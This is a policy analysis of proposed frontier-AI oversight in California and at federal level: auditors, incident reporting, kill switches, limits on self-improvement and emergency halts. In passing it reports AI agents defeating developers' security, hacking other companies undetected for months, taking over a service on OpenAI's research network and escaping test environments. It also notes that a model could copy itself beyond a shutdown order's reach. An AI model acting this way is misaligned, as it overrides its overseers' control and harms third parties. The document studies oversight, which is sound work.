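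### Who checks the results

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own staff miss. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of its research is done by AI.

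METR had to accept Anthropic's terms, as it had accepted OpenAI's. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers couldn't check its reasoning. Such evidence could indeed help competitors, so sending the full version to a regulator is probably better than publishing everything.

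ARI would start with government examiners, because it sees no healthy market in private ones yet. If such a market develops, developers would pay private evaluators through a fund the regulator controls, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. These rules would reduce an evaluator's temptation to please the developers who pay it. The government would keep doing some examinations itself, so it could repeat private evaluators' work and compare results.

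Guha and colleagues doubt that disclosure is as easy for governments as it looks. The regulator has to know what to ask for, and it needs auditors or whistleblowers to discover what a company has left out. They cite a 2020 executive order that required federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI. At most half of the agencies known to be using AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. If agencies couldn't agree on what counted as AI, companies will probably disagree about what counts as a capability jump, especially when reporting one costs them money.

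Guha and colleagues also note that some disclosures require information that nobody can yet collect. Their examples include forecasts of a system's effects and explanations of why a model produced a particular answer. Researchers haven't agreed how to judge such explanations. LawAI's proposal that developers report capabilities a model is "likely to reach" raises a similar difficulty. Pachocki, who has seen more of OpenAI's data than any regulator, wrote about the capabilities he expected next, "we may not be testing for them today".

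Some jumps in capability surprise everyone, and fining a developer for failing to predict one would punish it for ignorance that the whole field shares. Developers might also respond to such fines by listing every conceivable danger in every report, which would tell officials very little. American securities law protects companies from liability for some forecasts that turn out to be wrong, and AI law could do the same for forecasts made in good faith. Penalties would then apply when a developer fails to run the required tests, keep the records or report the results, all of which it can control.

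## Proposals to add safety standards and power to stop development

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take precautions. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mostly requires them to produce documents. In September 2026 he asked state officials how to bring back several measures from SB 1047, and by December lawmakers had introduced bills that would let the state limit what developers build.

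### From the veto to the executive order

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a large model down promptly and completely before they began training it. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly, developers would also have had to assess the model's risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and accept outside audits. SB 53 left out the shutdown and audit requirements.

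California Governor Newsom explained his change of course in *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026. He cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies. Some of these agents had worked undetected for months, so a duty to report alone would not have exposed them sooner.

Politics also played a part. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes growing public alarm, including a panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Several industry leaders had also just endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown.

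Newsom gave officials until 16 November to advise him on at least four changes to state law:

- Large frontier developers would have to let independent verifiers work inside their labs and carry out periodic audits.
- Independent verifiers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verifier would keep checking that it worked.
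- Developers would have to report a range of losses of control, including incidents like the recent ones.

Only the wider duty to report incidents is purely about information. The verifiers would check whether information was true, and the kill switch requirement would oblige developers to be able to shut down their systems.

Supporters of starting with information can point out that the state responded quickly: Newsom signed the order about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But news of the attack came from Hugging Face, not from a report under SB 53. If Hugging Face had been less observant, the state might have waited much longer for a reason to act.

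### Auditors that nobody has to hire

Newsom had signed two laws on independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, private bodies with enough expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. But neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

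SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If somebody later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $20 million. If an audit cuts that chance by a quarter, it saves $5 million, so a $5 million audit only breaks even. A developer that expects auditors to find something serious has good reason to avoid an audit, since the findings could help the plaintiff. Voluntary audits will therefore probably attract the more careful companies, much as the EPA's Audit Policy attracted disclosures of minor violations.

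The executive order required the state's Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and to complete the first stage of the register by 1 December. According to Moses, the rules for registered auditors begin in 2029. Even if legislators made audits compulsory in January, developers would have to wait for the state to certify auditors.

### What the November report would add

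The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency office, and published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The recommendations go beyond the questions Newsom had asked. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and keep verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

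The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom's order had not mentioned this.

Standards set by the state would remove the main weakness of SB 53. OpenAI, for example, could no longer answer a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex by clarifying its own document.

The recommendations also give private verifiers less power than the order had considered. Newsom had asked about checking developers' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. If developers could also choose their verifier, they would have an incentive to pick one with easy standards. Having the state set the baseline reduces this risk, though a lenient verifier could still overlook violations. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions,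 Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the section on verifiers but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays them.

Another proposed change would bring a company under the rules if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. SB 53 fines only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a new company could raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models, yet escape the fines because it had sold very little. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the idea of a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar one in 2025.

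Newsom's office argues that without strict checks and authority to act, dangerous incidents will become more frequent and people may lose their understanding and control of AI development. It doesn't estimate how likely this is. Losing that understanding would undermine information duties, and fines couldn't fix this, because a company can't report what nobody there understands. If AI systems design the next model and people review little of the work, the staff who write the company's reports may not know what to put in them. That is a reason to limit self-improvement, as well as to ask for more reports about it.

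Rob Reich of Stanford, one of the expert advisers, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria sandwiches get more oversight than its AI models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The comparison makes regulating AI models sound easier than it is, because food inspectors know what makes a sandwich dangerous, whereas the state would have to write standards for hazards that even developers don't fully understand.

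A state would need timely reports to use a shutdown power. California couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because neither the state nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An order also works only while the developer controls the computers running the model, so it would do little about a model that had copied itself elsewhere or that outsiders had already downloaded.

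### The bills introduced in December

By September, neither Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, nor Steve Hilton, the Republican, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra won the election, and after the recommendations came out, he promised to start working with the legislature in January on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

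On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the act would limit the computing power a developer could use to make its systems improve themselves. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing the technology. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's emergency office could restrict the deployment of frontier models and require companies to do more research into their risks.

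KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these measures "speed limits". Lawmakers also want to place independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Other bills that Attorney General Rob Bonta supports would add to SB 53's reporting requirements and address developers' liability for harm.

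A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on danger, but the evaluators would have to know what the computing was for. If the law let a developer use 20% of its computing power for self-improvement, a developer using 30% could appear to comply by relabelling a third of that work as safety research. Even an honest developer would find some of the work hard to classify. An AI system that finds flaws in other models makes them safer, but the same skill could help it build a better successor. Counting chips wouldn't be enough to classify such work, so the evaluators would need to see the code and the experiments.

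None of these bills is law. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and California's laws usually take effect the following January, so most of the new duties might not apply until 2028. Moses explains that legislators could bring them in sooner with a two-thirds vote. Newsom had floated a special session in September, and AVERI urged him to call one. Moses also expects resistance from Washington, where a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

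### Federal proposals

Besides the reporting rules for automated research described earlier, ARI's blueprint would set federal safety standards. These would apply to developers that had started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering biological and other weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A regulator would decide what made a framework adequate and could penalise developers that fell short. Government examiners would check both the framework and whether the developer followed it.

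Senior officials could order a temporary halt to the development, internal use or release of a model that risked severe harm. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. A mistaken order that stopped all of a developer's models for three days would affect every hospital or business that relied on them. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion would also lose about $165 million in revenue.

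Anthropic has put forward a narrower plan. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

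Amodei's own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is stronger. It would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing and evaluators inside their labs, and it would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump in September, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

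| Proposal | Who would check developers | Power to stop or limit a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | Independent testers | The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap self-improvement |
| Becker's bill | Independent evaluators | The state could restrict deployment, with limits on computing for self-improvement |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private ones | Officials could order a halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court |
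| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government would have to convince a court first |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside labs | The government could block risky training, and developers would wait between model generations |
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by the companies | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

ARI's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill differ most over when the government could stop a model. ARI would let officials stop a model and justify the order to a court afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running while the government made its case. If an AI agent can break into another company's systems within hours, even a quick hearing could come too late to prevent the break-in.

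ARI's plan and Anthropic's draft also treat state laws differently. Under ARI's plan, following the federal rules would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, though the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. A weak but broadly worded federal law could cancel much of what California is trying to do.

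ARI also says the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. This is hard to reconcile with Newsom's complaint that Trump leaves AI companies to police themselves, although officials could be blocking some releases informally while writing few rules. If ARI is right, the practical choice in Washington may be whether to publish limits on the government's power to stop models.

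### Information first or standards now

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the best case for starting with information. Like the 2025 California report, it argues that laws such as SB 53 should produce evidence for later rules, because acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. Some of its writers helped to design that approach, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report. They also recommend going beyond SB 53, with better evaluation, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to self-improving AI.

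Supporters of immediate safety standards reply that reports don't remove a danger unless someone has the authority to act on them. The EPA's experience with asbestos supports this view, because the agency had plenty of evidence but could not defend its ban in court. In the earlier model, a perfect test had no value if nobody could stop the release. Supporters also argue that the first serious violation could be irreversible, in which case nobody could apply the lessons from it.

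They also dispute the premise that nobody knows what to require. At Becker's press conference, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies mostly skip basic safety practices that could reduce the danger, because they have no time and fear falling behind. If he is right, competition is a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge, and a regulator could at least require the basics. For example, enough is already known to require developers to secure a test environment before switching off a model's safeguards against hacking. Standards for detecting a deceptive model are much harder to write.

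The value of a safety standard depends as much on how well it would work as on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose that spending a year gathering more evidence carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in irreversible harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Standards written today would be worth $5 billion if they prevented half of that harm, but only $0.5 billion if they were mostly bad guesses and prevented a twentieth. If following the standards and correcting their mistakes costs $2 billion, they are worth having only in the first case.

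Bad rules can also last a long time. Congress took 40 years to fix the Toxic Substances Control Act's weak power to require chemical tests. But because the law stayed weak for so long, this delay is also a reason against starting with information. A legislature that passes a reporting law and plans to add stronger powers later may never add them.

ARI would have its regulator review the standards periodically, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Safety margins could never fall below the previous level, which would stop companies from weakening their promises under competitive pressure. This rule could also preserve early mistakes, because regulators who found that a precaution was useless would have to prove that dropping it didn't lower the margin. A shorter expiry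 date for individual standards would reduce this problem but would lead to more frequent lobbying.

Another objection is that standards favour large firms, because compliance costs small companies as much as large ones. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that sells $20 billion of AI services a year, but 10% for one that sells $100 million. ARI's thresholds would spare most small companies. The objection applies more to California's recommendations, since Newsom's office says the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. The legislature could set lighter standards for companies whose models can't do anything very dangerous.

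*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. That suspicion is reasonable when a leading company asks for regulation, but it doesn't show that a particular rule is bad. A waiting period between model generations would slow Anthropic as well as its competitors. The company's draft bill deserves more suspicion, because it would use unlicensed evaluators and set a high bar for blocking a model.

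Regulatory capture is also a danger for information duties. If developers know the most about evaluations, they will have a lot of influence over which ones regulators ask for. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, another of its writers had joined California's emergency office, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. None of this implies misconduct, but a regulator may have to negotiate with the people who designed its rules.

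ARI would restrict moves between jobs as examiners and jobs at developers, and rotate the examiners. If private verifiers took over most of the work, a developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Verifiers would also lose any protection from lawsuits once the public depended on their work. These rules would make it harder for developers to capture examiners and verifiers, but they would also make the jobs less attractive, and there are already too few people who can do them.

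### Letting reports trigger stronger powers

A middle position is to give the government strong powers but make their use depend on what it learns. In ARI's plan, an incident report or a whistleblower's complaint could lead to an extra examination of the developer. If the examiners found an imminent risk of severe harm, officials could cite this finding to justify an emergency order. The regulator would also use what it learned to revise the standards. This requires less foresight than writing every rule in advance, and officials could still act before the next legislative session. The European Commission already has some power to restrict models after evaluating them.

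OpenAI's July incident shows how a safety standard might work. On 5 July, the company found that agents had taken over a service on its research network. A court might not have approved an emergency halt then, because the agents hadn't yet harmed anybody outside OpenAI. But before OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, examiners could have asked why it thought its repaired environment was secure. If a federal standard had required proof that the environment was secure before testing could resume, the examiners might have kept the tests stopped without an emergency order. A report in June about the first escapes would have given them more time.

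This arrangement discourages reporting by making it more expensive. Suppose admitting an incident costs a developer $50 million, as before, and now also carries a 10% chance of a halt that would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of the incident becoming known rises to $250 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for silence would have to reach $1 billion, instead of $200 million, before the developer gained by reporting. ARI's promise not to penalise truthful disclosures wouldn't prevent this, because a halt can cost a developer as much as a fine even if the law doesn't call it a penalty.

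Examiners inside the labs would make incidents harder to hide. If they raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty of about $63 million would be enough. Labs also couldn't avoid government scrutiny by staying silent, because the examinations would be regular.

Another way to protect reporting is to let developers stop work themselves. ARI would require every safety framework to set out the conditions under which the company must halt development or deployment. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the dispute. A developer that paused, reported the problem and fixed it would be following its own framework, and officials would need an emergency order only if it failed to pause.
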